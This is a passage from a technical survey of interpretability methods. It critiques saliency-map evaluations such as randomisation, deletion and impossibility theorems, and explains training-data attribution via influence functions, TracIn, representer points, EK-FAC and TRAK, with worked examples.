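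The proof covers only random weights, and the argument for trained networks is approximate. Trained filters do not respond to some patches, such as those without edges, so the reconstruction leaves out parts of the image. Nie and colleagues argue that the later layers then combine the remaining patches in nearly the same way for every class. In VGG-16, giving the fully connected layers random weights hardly changed the heatmap. When an imperceptible alteration made the network classify a panda as a busby (a military fur hat), the plain gradient changed greatly, but the Guided Backpropagation heatmap still showed the panda.

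### Disputes over the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, everything except the digit is blank, so a random network responds to the digit, which is also what a trained network should use. The two heatmaps can therefore look alike even if the method is perfectly faithful. Many ImageNet photographs have a similar problem because they show a single object near the centre.

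They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something conspicuous. In one, a picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and separate networks learned to identify the digit or the shape. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In the examples they show, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed this test, marking the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for a random one.

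These results are compatible with Nie and colleagues' explanation. If training makes the convolutional filters stop responding to baboons, a partial reconstruction of the image will leave the baboon out. Guided Backpropagation can therefore show what the filters discard without showing which of the remaining objects supports a particular class. Yona and Greenfeld did not test Grad-CAM. They conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak a basis for choosing between methods.

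Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the use of the test to rank methods. One of their objections concerns SSIM, which for each patch includes this factor:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_AB is the covariance between the two heatmaps in the patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the heatmaps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero, so the factor is close to zero, which counts as a large change. A method that returned random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so plain gradients have an unfair advantage.

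Their other objection is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower layers intact, and strong activations there tend to dominate the later layers. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two equally large groups of activations, one ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the weak group contributes more only about 3% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, even the class scores can stay partly the same. In a ResNet-34, the scores before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated, so a faithful heatmap should also stay partly the same.

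Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test. For 1,000 ImageNet images, they blurred the 30 regions that each heatmap marked most strongly and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which reverses the order from the randomisation test. If a photograph contains one main object, blurring the places where a heatmap redraws that object will lower the score for its class, so this result does not show that Guided Backpropagation can tell classes apart.

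Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, also did well in the occlusion test. Although five of the paper's authors helped invent LRP, the paper's conclusion is modest. The authors accept that an explanation should change when the parameters do, but they recommend using the parameter-change test only to detect whether the explanation changes at all.

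Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. The first averages each heatmap over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing heatmaps, and randomises the layers from the bottom up. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad then did worse, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18, so noise does not explain most of the difference.

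The second version compares the entropy of heatmaps rather than the heatmaps themselves. It sorts a heatmap's values into bins and calculates their entropy, which is higher when the values spread more evenly over the bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy once all the network's parameters are random. Guided Backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad on this measure. In some settings, Grad-CAM ranked slightly below a heatmap of random values. That is a poor result for Grad-CAM, but it is also a reason to doubt the measure, which is based on the assumption that a network with random parameters should give a more complex heatmap.

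All the methods' heatmaps changed to some degree when the parameters were randomized, so Hedström and colleagues count every method as passing, including Guided Backpropagation. But all of them scored poorly in absolute terms. The researchers also measured how consistently the tests behave. The original test and its two repaired versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect. These scores are too low for any one version's ranking to settle which method is more faithful.

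### Adding a constant to every image

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether heatmaps change when nothing relevant to the prediction has changed. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then made a second network for the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0.

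To compensate, they changed only the constants in the first layer. If a unit in the first network computes w·x + b, and the shift adds m to every image, the matching unit in the second network has the constant b − w·m:

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

Every activation, output and gradient is therefore the same in both networks, and a faithful heatmap should be too.

Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation each gave identical heatmaps for the two networks. Gradient times input did not, because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted pixel values. If a black pixel has a gradient of 2, its score is 2 × 0 = 0 in the first network and 2 × (−1) = −2 in the second. Integrated Gradients failed with an all-zero baseline but passed with a black image as the baseline. Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern instead of a single number, and Integrated Gradients failed with the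 black baseline too. With another shift, they made a hand-drawn cat appear in the heatmap for a digit.

The failures of Integrated Gradients come mostly from using baselines that don't match. Zero means black in the first network but white in the second, so a baseline of zeros compares the digit with a different image in each. Shifting the baseline along with the image would make the heatmaps identical. The experiment still shows how much the choice of baseline matters, and for text or sound it may be unclear what baseline would represent missing input.

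Kindermans and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but it would pass automatically because it uses only activations and gradients that the shift leaves unchanged. Guided Backpropagation passes for a similar reason, even though it largely reproduces the input image. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Deleting and restoring patches

Deletion and insertion tests keep the network fixed and change the image. The deletion test removes patches in order, starting with those the heatmap marks most strongly, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the heatmap marks the patches the network uses, confidence falls quickly and the area under the confidence curve is small. The insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the patches in the same order, so a large area is better.

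These tests measure faithfulness more directly than the randomisation test does, because they check whether the output depends on the marked regions. Because these tests remove regions cumulatively, they can also detect evidence that appears twice, such as two identical watermarks, which occluding one patch at a time can miss.

An image with pixels removed may look like nothing in the training set, so the network's confidence can fall because of the holes rather than the missing content. Hooker and colleagues, whose work Poolpol and colleagues summarise, therefore removed the pixels that the heatmaps marked most strongly and retrained the network on the damaged images. If the heatmaps marked the important pixels, the retrained network should be much less accurate. Several heatmap methods did about as well as a random ranking of pixels.

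Retraining adapts the network to the holes, but the retrained network may use evidence that the original ignored. In the invented example of the watermarked cats, a network retrained without the watermarks might recognise the cats themselves just as accurately. The test would then give a bad score to a heatmap that correctly showed the original network's reliance on the watermark. Instead of retraining, later methods such as ROAD try to fill the holes with more natural-looking content.

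### A comparison on breast MRI

In September 2026, Poolpol and colleagues published a study of how the results of deletion depend on what replaces the missing patches. They used 1,022 three-dimensional MRI scans of single breasts, each labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". A vision transformer processed each scan slice by slice, and a second transformer combined the slices into a prediction. The model classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. It found 53% of the malignant cases, and 77% of its malignant predictions were correct.

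The researchers compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM with three methods for transformers that combine gradients with attention weights, which govern how much information each token takes from the others. These were Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR. They removed patches in four ways:

- Black masking replaced them with a value far below any in the test scans.
- White masking used a value far above any in the test scans.
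- Minimum-intensity masking used the lowest value in the scan itself.
- Attention masking stopped the transformer from using the patches at all, so nothing had to replace them.

The table gives the area under the deletion curve, averaged over the three classes. Lower is better.

| Order of deletion | Black | White | Minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
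| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Under black masking, all the methods scored within 0.009 of a random order, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. The black patches were so unlike anything in the scans that they probably disrupted the network wherever they were. Under attention masking, every method clearly beat the random order. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled way to remove a patch and used it for their other tests.

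The paper concludes that the ranking depends strongly on how one removes the patches, but its table supports a weaker conclusion. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout came first or second in every column, and most of the changes in order were between methods with nearly equal scores. The choice of replacement affected the size of the differences much more than the ranking. The paper also gives two scores for GMAR under attention masking, 0.412 in this table and about 0.445 in another.

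Grad-CAM looked more faithful than HiResCAM in the experiment, although it is less faithful in theory. Under attention masking, where lower is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and HiResCAM 0.417. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so the difference is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of scans. On insertion, where higher is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.637 and HiResCAM 0.583.

Draelos and Carin proved HiResCAM's guarantee only for convolutional networks that end in a single fully connected layer, so the result does not contradict it. The breast MRI classifier passes its tokens through further nonlinear steps, including the second transformer. The gradient then describes only the effect of a tiny change, while deletion removes whole patches. If the gradient varies erratically from patch to patch, Grad-CAM's averaging may help by smoothing out the noise, though the study did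 not test this explanation. On everyday photographs, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that HiResCAM scored better on average than Grad-CAM when they removed or restored pixels.

The ranking changed in another comparison in the study. Some methods use only attention weights and give one heatmap for all classes. To compare the other methods with these, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each method's heatmaps over the three classes, using the absolute values of the gradients. HiResCAM's deletion score barely changed, from 0.417 to 0.421, but Grad-CAM's rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which put HiResCAM ahead on both deletion and insertion. Grad-CAM's advantage in this network therefore seems to come from separating the classes rather than from better finding regions that matter to the network in general.

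The classifier's modest accuracy is another reason for caution. A network that has learned only part of the task may use diffuse or unstable evidence, and explanation methods that work well on it may not work well on a better network. Poolpol and colleagues argue that an explanation should be faithful to a bad model as well as to a good one. This is true by definition, but it doesn't ensure that the same method will be faithful to both. The study also used only one dataset and one network, so it cannot show which method is more faithful on transformers generally.

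It does illustrate why looking at heatmaps is not enough. In the malignant case it shows, all the class-specific methods marked the lesion area. A doctor would have found each heatmap plausible, but the methods' deletion scores over the whole test set differed considerably.

### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

The experiments above examine particular networks, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies to a family of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. SHAP divides a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's effect over different combinations of features.

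The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline (or its average output, if the baseline is a set of examples). Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. People often cite both properties as reasons to trust these methods.

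Suppose a bank's model adds up a function of income and a function of age, and the baseline income is zero. Linearity and completeness together force the income score to equal the income function at the applicant's income minus its value at zero. Nothing else about the function can affect the score. Two models can therefore give the same score and behave in opposite ways:

| Income (thousands) | 0 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
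|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for income, model A | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Points for income, model B | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

An applicant who earns 50,000 gets an income score of 5 from both models. Earning more would help this applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. The plain gradient at 50,000 would tell the models apart, because it is positive in A and negative in B. A score of zero can be just as misleading, because a function can rise and fall between the baseline and the applicant's income and return to its starting value.

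Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to choosing between two hypotheses about how the output responds to a small change in one feature, for example that it rises or that it falls. Someone who ignores the attribution and guesses "falls" with probability p is right with probability p when the output falls and 1 − p when it rises, so the two probabilities sum to 1 for any p. The theorem implies that someone who relies only on a complete and linear attribution cannot guarantee a higher sum across all the models that fit the hypotheses.

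The proof also assumes that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the person cares about, as a black image normally does. It further requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to behave one way near the input and another way further away. Reasonably large ReLU networks are rich enough because they can represent any piecewise linear function.

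The theorem rules out two common inferences. A positive score does not imply that increasing a feature would increase the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew the second inference. It concluded from near-zero Shapley values (the quantities that SHAP estimates) that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment.

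The guarantee has to hold for every model in a large class, including models unlike those people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the methods can fail on average over a set of polynomial models, and they report failures on eight standard datasets of tables and images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that it is unsurprising if one number per feature cannot describe a highly nonlinear model, but it proves that such attributions fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

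Heatmaps still have several uses despite the theorem. The plain gradient gives the effect of a very small change, and most attribution methods are correct for linear models. Someone who knows more about the model than the theorem assumes may also draw sound conclusions. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with the feature altered. For example, to find out whether a network uses a watermark on an X-ray, one can change the watermark and record the output. This takes more computation and requires deciding in advance what to test.

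The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, which has no baseline and whose scores do not generally add up to the class score. HiResCAM's guarantee falls under the exception for linear models, because it applies only when the part of the network after the last convolutional layer is linear. The earlier part of the network is not linear, so the heatmap cannot be used to predict what would happen if someone changed the corresponding part of the photograph.

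## Scoring training examples by their gradients

Training updates a network's parameters using the gradient of the loss with respect to those parameters. This gradient therefore connects the network to its training examples, unlike the gradients used for heatmaps. Several methods score a training example by comparing its gradient with the gradient for a new input. The new input is usually labelled with the class that the network predicted for it.

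### Reweighting one training example

The influence function of Koh and Liang estimates how the loss on a new input would change if the network had trained without one example. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the network has parameters θ. With n training examples, training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

Suppose one training example z gets a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. The minimum moves from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ, where the gradient of the new sum is zero:

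∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

If ε is small, Δ is small too, and ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R with respect to every pair of parameters. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was the old minimum. Dropping the products of ε and Δ leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore:

Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Every example has a weight of 1/n in R, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The parameters then change by (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂). Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss on the new input z′ gives the estimated rise in that loss:

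I(z, z′) = (1/n) ∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive score means that z helped, because removing it would raise the loss on z′. This matches the leave-one-out definition of influence, but papers use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign and no 1/n because it describes the effect of adding weight to z. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses that sign, so a positive score there also means that removing the example would make the model less confident.

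A simple model shows how accurate the estimate is. The model predicts the same number θ for every input, and its loss is half the squared difference between θ and the correct value. If the training values are 1, 2 and 6, the best θ is their average, 3. For the value 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 1. Dividing by the number of training values, removing the 6 should change θ by −3/3 = −1, to 2. The best θ is actually 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The estimated change is too small because it extrapolates from an infinitesimal change in weight. With n training values, the true change is n/(n − 1) times the estimate, so with 1,000 values the two differ by only 0.1%.

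Koh and Liang also used influence functions to trace an error they had deliberately introduced. They trained a logistic regression model on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, 3 had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, so 3 of the remaining 4 had returned. The model trained on the remaining data misclassified many children in the test set.

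For one of the misclassified children, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients on the list. The three who had returned pushed the model towards its mistake, and the fourth pushed against it. The model's coefficients were less revealing, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. Conditions were favourable, though, because logistic regression fits the assumptions of the derivation and there were only four children. With the 300 watermarked cats, removing one would have little effect because the others would teach the model the same thing.

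### What the inverse Hessian does

Without the inverse Hessian, the influence function would be the dot product of two gradients, divided by n. The Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set. A large second derivative means that the average loss rises steeply when a parameter moves, so the other examples limit how far that parameter shifts. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

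Suppose a model has two parameters that do not interact, and the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to them are 4 and 0.25. Suppose also that the gradients for the training example and the new input are both (1, 1). Each parameter contributes 1 to the dot product of the gradients. With the inverse Hessian included, the first parameter contributes 1/4 = 0.25 and the second contributes 1/0.25 = 4. The second parameter accounts for 94% of the total because the other training examples barely constrain it, so a single example can move it a long way.

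The Hessian of a network with 10 million parameters has 100 trillion entries, which would take 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang avoid computing it by using products of the Hessian with vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Repeated products can approximate H⁻¹∇L(z′, θ̂), and this approximation is computed only once for each new input. Its dot product with each training example's gradient then gives that example's score.

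One such procedure, LiSSA, extends a familiar series to matrices:

1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …

For h = 0.5, the terms 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on add up to 2, which equals 1/h. Each step of LiSSA adds another term and estimates the Hessian from only a few training examples. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) report in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that accurate results often take thousands of steps.

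The derivation also assumes that there is a single best set of parameters and that training reaches it. Neural networks break these assumptions because many sets of parameters can fit the data equally well, and training usually stops early. The loss may then be flat in some directions, so that the Hessian has no inverse, or curve downwards in others. Koh and Liang deal with this by damping, which adds a positive number λ to the curvature in every direction. In the two-parameter example, a λ of 0.25 would lower the second parameter's contribution from 4 to 2, but the first parameter's only from 0.25 to 0.235.

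Damping also changes what the score means. Grosse and colleagues interpret the damped score as a finished network's response to giving one example slightly more weight, while penalizing changes to its outputs on the training set and to its parameters. This response is more local than the effect of retraining from scratch without the example, and tests comparing scores with retraining have given mixed results for neural networks.

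### Following the loss through training

A simpler score follows from a single training step. In its plainest form, stochastic gradient descent takes one training example z and changes the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on a new input z′ falls by approximately:

η ∇L(z′, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

Apart from the constant, this is the influence function with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix. A positive dot product means that learning from z also reduced the loss on z′.

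*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up these reductions over all of training. The ideal version measures the loss on the new input before and after every step and credits the change to the example used in that step. Examples with positive totals are called proponents, and those with negative totals are called opponents. The totals add up to the loss on the new input at the start of training minus the loss at the end.

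The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls TracIn the counterpart of Integrated Gradients for training examples. TracIn follows the path of the parameters during training and divides the change in the loss among the training examples, much as Integrated Gradients divides the change in the class score among the pixels.

The ideal version is impractical because it requires knowing the new input before training begins. It also assumes that each step uses one example, which, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* points out, would make training far too slow. When a step uses a batch of several examples, the loss changes once for the whole batch, and that change alone doesn't show how much each example contributed. The dot products can be used to estimate each example's share, because the gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients.

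To avoid replaying every step, Garima and colleagues use checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training. With parameters θₖ and learning rate ηₖ at checkpoint k, the practical score is:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z′, θₖ) · ∇L(z, θₖ)

In a small digit classifier, the changes in loss predicted by the dot products correlated at 0.978 with the actual changes at each step. Calculating the scores only at saved checkpoints, rather than at every step, loses more accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using only some of the checkpoints may make the scores less accurate. In the digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step calculation than the final checkpoint did, because gradients become very small once the loss has levelled off.

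TracIn treats duplicates differently from leave-one-out retraining. Retraining without one of the 300 watermarked cat images would change almost nothing, but TracIn would give each of them some of the credit for lowering the loss. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage over influence functions. But this difference also means that a TracIn score does not estimate the effect of removing an example, so it is not an influence in the strict sense.

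The ideal score also depends on the order of the training examples. If the first of two identical examples lowers the loss on a new input from 2.0 to 1.2 and the second lowers it from 1.2 to 0.9, the first gets a score of 0.8 and the second 0.3. The checkpoint version gives both the same score because their gradients are identical at every checkpoint.

Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by using it to find mislabelled images. They gave 10% of the images in CIFAR-10 an incorrect label, trained a network, and ranked the training images by each one's TracIn score for its influence on itself. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. Rankings made with influence functions or representer points, another method based on the last layer, had less than half of them in the first 20%.

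An example's TracIn score for itself is the sum of its squared gradient lengths, weighted by the learning rates. The test therefore shows that mislabelled images have large gradients at some point in training, but not that TracIn finds the right training examples for a particular prediction. Much of TracIn's lead probably comes from using checkpoints from earlier in training, when the network still predicted different labels for many of the mislabelled images. By the end, the network reproduced 99.6% of the training labels, so it must have learned at least 96% of the wrong ones, and its errors on them would have been small.

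### Gradients and latent space

For the last layer of a classifier, gradient similarity has an exact relation to latent similarity. Let h be the vector of activations in the last hidden layer and W the weights that turn it into class scores, Wh. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to the class scores is the prediction error e, the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. The gradient for the weight between unit j and class c is then e_c hⱼ, the class's error times the unit's activation.

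The dot product of two examples' gradients is the sum, over all classes and units, of e_c hⱼ e′_c h′ⱼ. This splits into two factors:

∇L(z) · ∇L(z′) = (e · e′)(h · h′)

The first factor is the similarity of the errors, and the second is the latent similarity, measured by a dot product. Garima and colleagues derive the same rule for any fully connected layer and use it to save computation. The last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, has 2,048 activations and 1,000 classes. One can store the activations and the 1,000 errors, 3,048 numbers in all, instead of a gradient with 2,048,000 entries.

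In the following example, a network with two classes and two units in its last hidden layer classifies a test example and two training examples, A and B. All three belong to the first class. The network gives that class a probability of 0.9 for the test example, 0.99 for A and 0.4 for B, so it misclassifies B.

| | Test example | Training example A | Training example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations h | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
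| Error e | (−0.1, 0.1) | (−0.01, 0.01) | (−0.6, 0.6) |
| Error similarity with the test example | | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| Latent similarity with the test example | | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Gradient dot product | | 0.0018 | 0.06 |
| Gradient cosine | | 0.994 | 0.707 |

The dot product scores B about 33 times as high as A, even though A is closer to the test example in latent space, because B's error is 60 times as large. The gradient cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients. This removes the effect of error size, so A ranks first.

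Poorly fitted examples therefore dominate rankings by dot product, and the same few can appear for many different inputs. Garima and colleagues met this problem when they applied TracIn to a classifier of Wikipedia articles. They removed misclassified training examples from the lists, which made the pattern clearer but left out some of the highest-scoring examples. For an article about the Spanish politician Manuel Azaña, the strongest remaining opponents were articles labelled "artist", including one about a pop singer who was also a politician.

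B's high score correctly reflects that B would change the network more than A in the next training step. At the same learning rate, a step on B would lower the test loss about 33 times as much as a step on A. A may have had a large effect earlier, before the network learned to classify it, which is a reason to include early checkpoints. The cosine has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the gradient's size. If A's error shrank to (−0.0001, 0.0001), its gradient would be almost zero, but its cosine would still be 0.994.

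With only two classes, the gradient cosine for the last layer adds very little to latent similarity. Every error vector is a positive multiple of (−1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on the label, so the gradient cosine is the cosine of the activations, with a minus sign if the labels differ. With more classes, it also reflects the kind of mistake. If the classes are cat, dog and truck, a cat picture that the network partly mistakes for a dog might have an error of (−0.3, 0.3, 0), and a cat picture that it partly mistakes for a truck might have one of (−0.3, 0, 0.3). The cosine of these errors is 0.5, so the gradient cosine of the two pictures would be only 0.5 even if their activations were identical.

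Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine for finding similar examples, because its top match almost always came from the predicted class. They also describe relative influence, which multiplies both gradients by H^(−1/2) before taking the cosine. This keeps the correction for the rest of the training set but stops examples from scoring higher just because their gradients are large.

The factorisation also shows why the Hessian matters even in a one-layer model. Koh and Liang trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using raw pixels in place of hidden activations. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 therefore appears to help the model classify a test 7, and every training 1 appears to hurt. The full influence function showed that many training 7s were harmful.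 ReLU activations are also never negative, so a plain dot product on the last layer of a two-class network has the same limitation.

### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, use the last layer's gradient to divide a class score among the training examples. Their method requires a linear last layer and a penalty on its weights, so that training minimises the average loss plus λ‖W‖². Training must also reach a point where the gradient of this total with respect to W is zero:

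(1/n) Σᵢ eᵢhᵢᵀ + 2λW = 0

Solving for W gives W = −(1/2λn) Σᵢ eᵢhᵢᵀ, so the weights are a sum with one term for each training example. Multiplying by the test example's activations h gives its class scores:

Wh = Σᵢ αᵢ (hᵢ · h), where αᵢ = −eᵢ/(2λn)

Each training example's contribution to a class's score is its latent similarity to the test example multiplied by a weight that depends on the training example's error. If the training example belongs to that class, its error for the class is negative, and it raises the score when the latent similarity is positive. Yeh and colleagues call examples that raise the score excitatory and those that lower it inhibitory.

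In one example, a network labelled an antelope as a deer. Many of the strongest inhibitory examples for "antelope" were pictures of antelopes with other animals, labelled as the other animal. These labels may explain the mistake, and excitatory examples alone would not have revealed them.

Most trained networks do not meet the conditions exactly, so Yeh and colleagues train the last layer further, with the penalty, to reproduce the original network's outputs. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the procedure took less than a minute, and the new outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the original ones.

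The sum is exact for the adjusted network, but its terms do not measure each training example's influence. The training examples together shaped the earlier layers, which produce hᵢ and h, so removing one example could change every activation and every other example's error. The formula holds these fixed.

Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, found two further problems. The ranking depends on λ. For one CIFAR-10 image, three different training images ranked first at different values of λ between 0.00001 and 0.1. The ranking also barely changes between test examples with the same predicted class. Four such test images had the same top three training images in the same order.

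In the two-class example, the contributions to the first class for the test example are proportional to 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for A and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for B. If the test example had exactly the same activations as A, A's value would be 0.01 × 0.82 = 0.0082 and B's would still be 0.3. The errors can differ by factors of hundreds, while latent similarities within a class differ much less, so the same poorly fitted examples keep ranking first.

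Sui and colleagues' replacement, RPS-LJE, needs no penalty. They take one small step from the trained weights W in the direction that raises the loss, which gives nearby weights W*. A linear approximation of the gradient around W* then recovers the trained weights:

W ≈ W* − (1/n) Σᵢ H*⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, W*)

Here H* is the Hessian for the last layer at W*. Multiplying by the test example's activations again gives a sum over training examples. Each training example contributes an equal share of the score under W*, plus a term specific to that example. The inverse Hessian in this term makes examples with large errors less dominant. In Sui and colleagues' examples, different test images of one class now had different top-ranked training images, and these rankings hardly changed when the researchers varied the step size.

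As Sui and colleagues acknowledge, the repair brings the method close to an influence function for the last layer. Only the individual terms affect how training examples rank for a given test example, and these terms have nearly the same form as the influence function's. The repair also loses much of what made representer points attractive, because W* is so close to W that the individual terms must nearly cancel, and almost the entire class score is divided equally among the training examples. In tests on finding wrong labels, RPS-LJE was at most 3% better than the other methods.

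### Kronecker-factored Hessians

Restricting the calculation to the last layer means it takes little computing, but it ignores what the earlier layers learned from each example. Grosse and colleagues include more layers, in models with up to 52 billion parameters, by approximating the Hessian with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

The first approximation replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear functions of the parameters near their current values. Its curvature is never negative, so damping always makes it invertible. The second approximation ignores interactions between layers, which leaves a separate block for each layer. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block would still have about 281 trillion entries.

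The next approximation uses the fact that the gradient of any fully connected layer has the same structure as that of the last layer. For one example, it is the product of the input activations h and the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs, again written e. If h and e vary independently across examples, the block is the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, C_h and C_e. C_h contains the average products of pairs of activations, and C_e contains the same averages for output gradients. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the two matrices have a total of 33.6 million entries.

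Inverting the small matrices is enough to invert the whole block. Leaving out damping and the factor 1/n, the layer's contribution to the influence function becomes:

(e′ᵀ C_e⁻¹ e)(h′ᵀ C_h⁻¹ h)

This is again error similarity times latent similarity, but each factor now corrects for patterns that are common in the training data. If a unit has a high activation for almost every example, a high activation in both of two examples adds little to their similarity.

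The independence assumption is only approximate, since unusual activations may occur together with large errors. EK-FAC partly corrects for this by keeping the directions (eigenvectors) of the Kronecker product but re-estimating the average squared gradient along each one without assuming independence. Grosse and colleagues estimate these averages using labels drawn from the network's own predictions, because the Gauss-Newton Hessian requires these instead of the training labels.

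Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of computation, but one fit works for every later query, whereas LiSSA starts over for each one. Grosse and colleagues found that the two methods matched the local response they used as a target about equally well, and that both did better than the gradient dot product. They left out the attention layers and used only the feed-forward layers, which contain most of a transformer's parameters.

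After the Hessian, most of the remaining computation goes into the training gradients. Computing one for every text in the training set would take about as much computation as training the model, and repeating this for each query would multiply the work. Grosse and colleagues multiply the query gradients by the inverse Hessian, then compress them so that hundreds fit in memory. They can then compute each training gradient once, compare it with all the query gradients, and discard it.

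### Random projection and TRAK

Shortening the gradients also saves work. Multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix gives much shorter vectors whose dot products are close to those of the original gradients. Garima and colleagues reduced the last-layer gradients of a ResNet-50 to 1,472 numbers each. Storing these for 1.28 million training images takes about 7.5 gigabytes per checkpoint at four bytes per number, compared with more than 10 terabytes for the full last-layer gradients. Nearest-neighbour software can then search the shortened gradients as it would search activations.

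The random matrix can become too large. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million gradient entries, and reducing them to 4,096 numbers would take a random matrix with 69 billion entries. *LoRIF* (2026) describes using one small random matrix for the layer's inputs and another for its outputs instead. With 64 rows each, the two matrices have 524,288 entries in total.

TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, combines random projection with an influence estimate. It has five steps:

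1. Approximate the network's output as a linear function of its parameters. The output here is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. Training then resembles logistic regression with each example's gradient as its input.
2. Shorten each gradient to k numbers with a random matrix. The result for example i is φᵢ.
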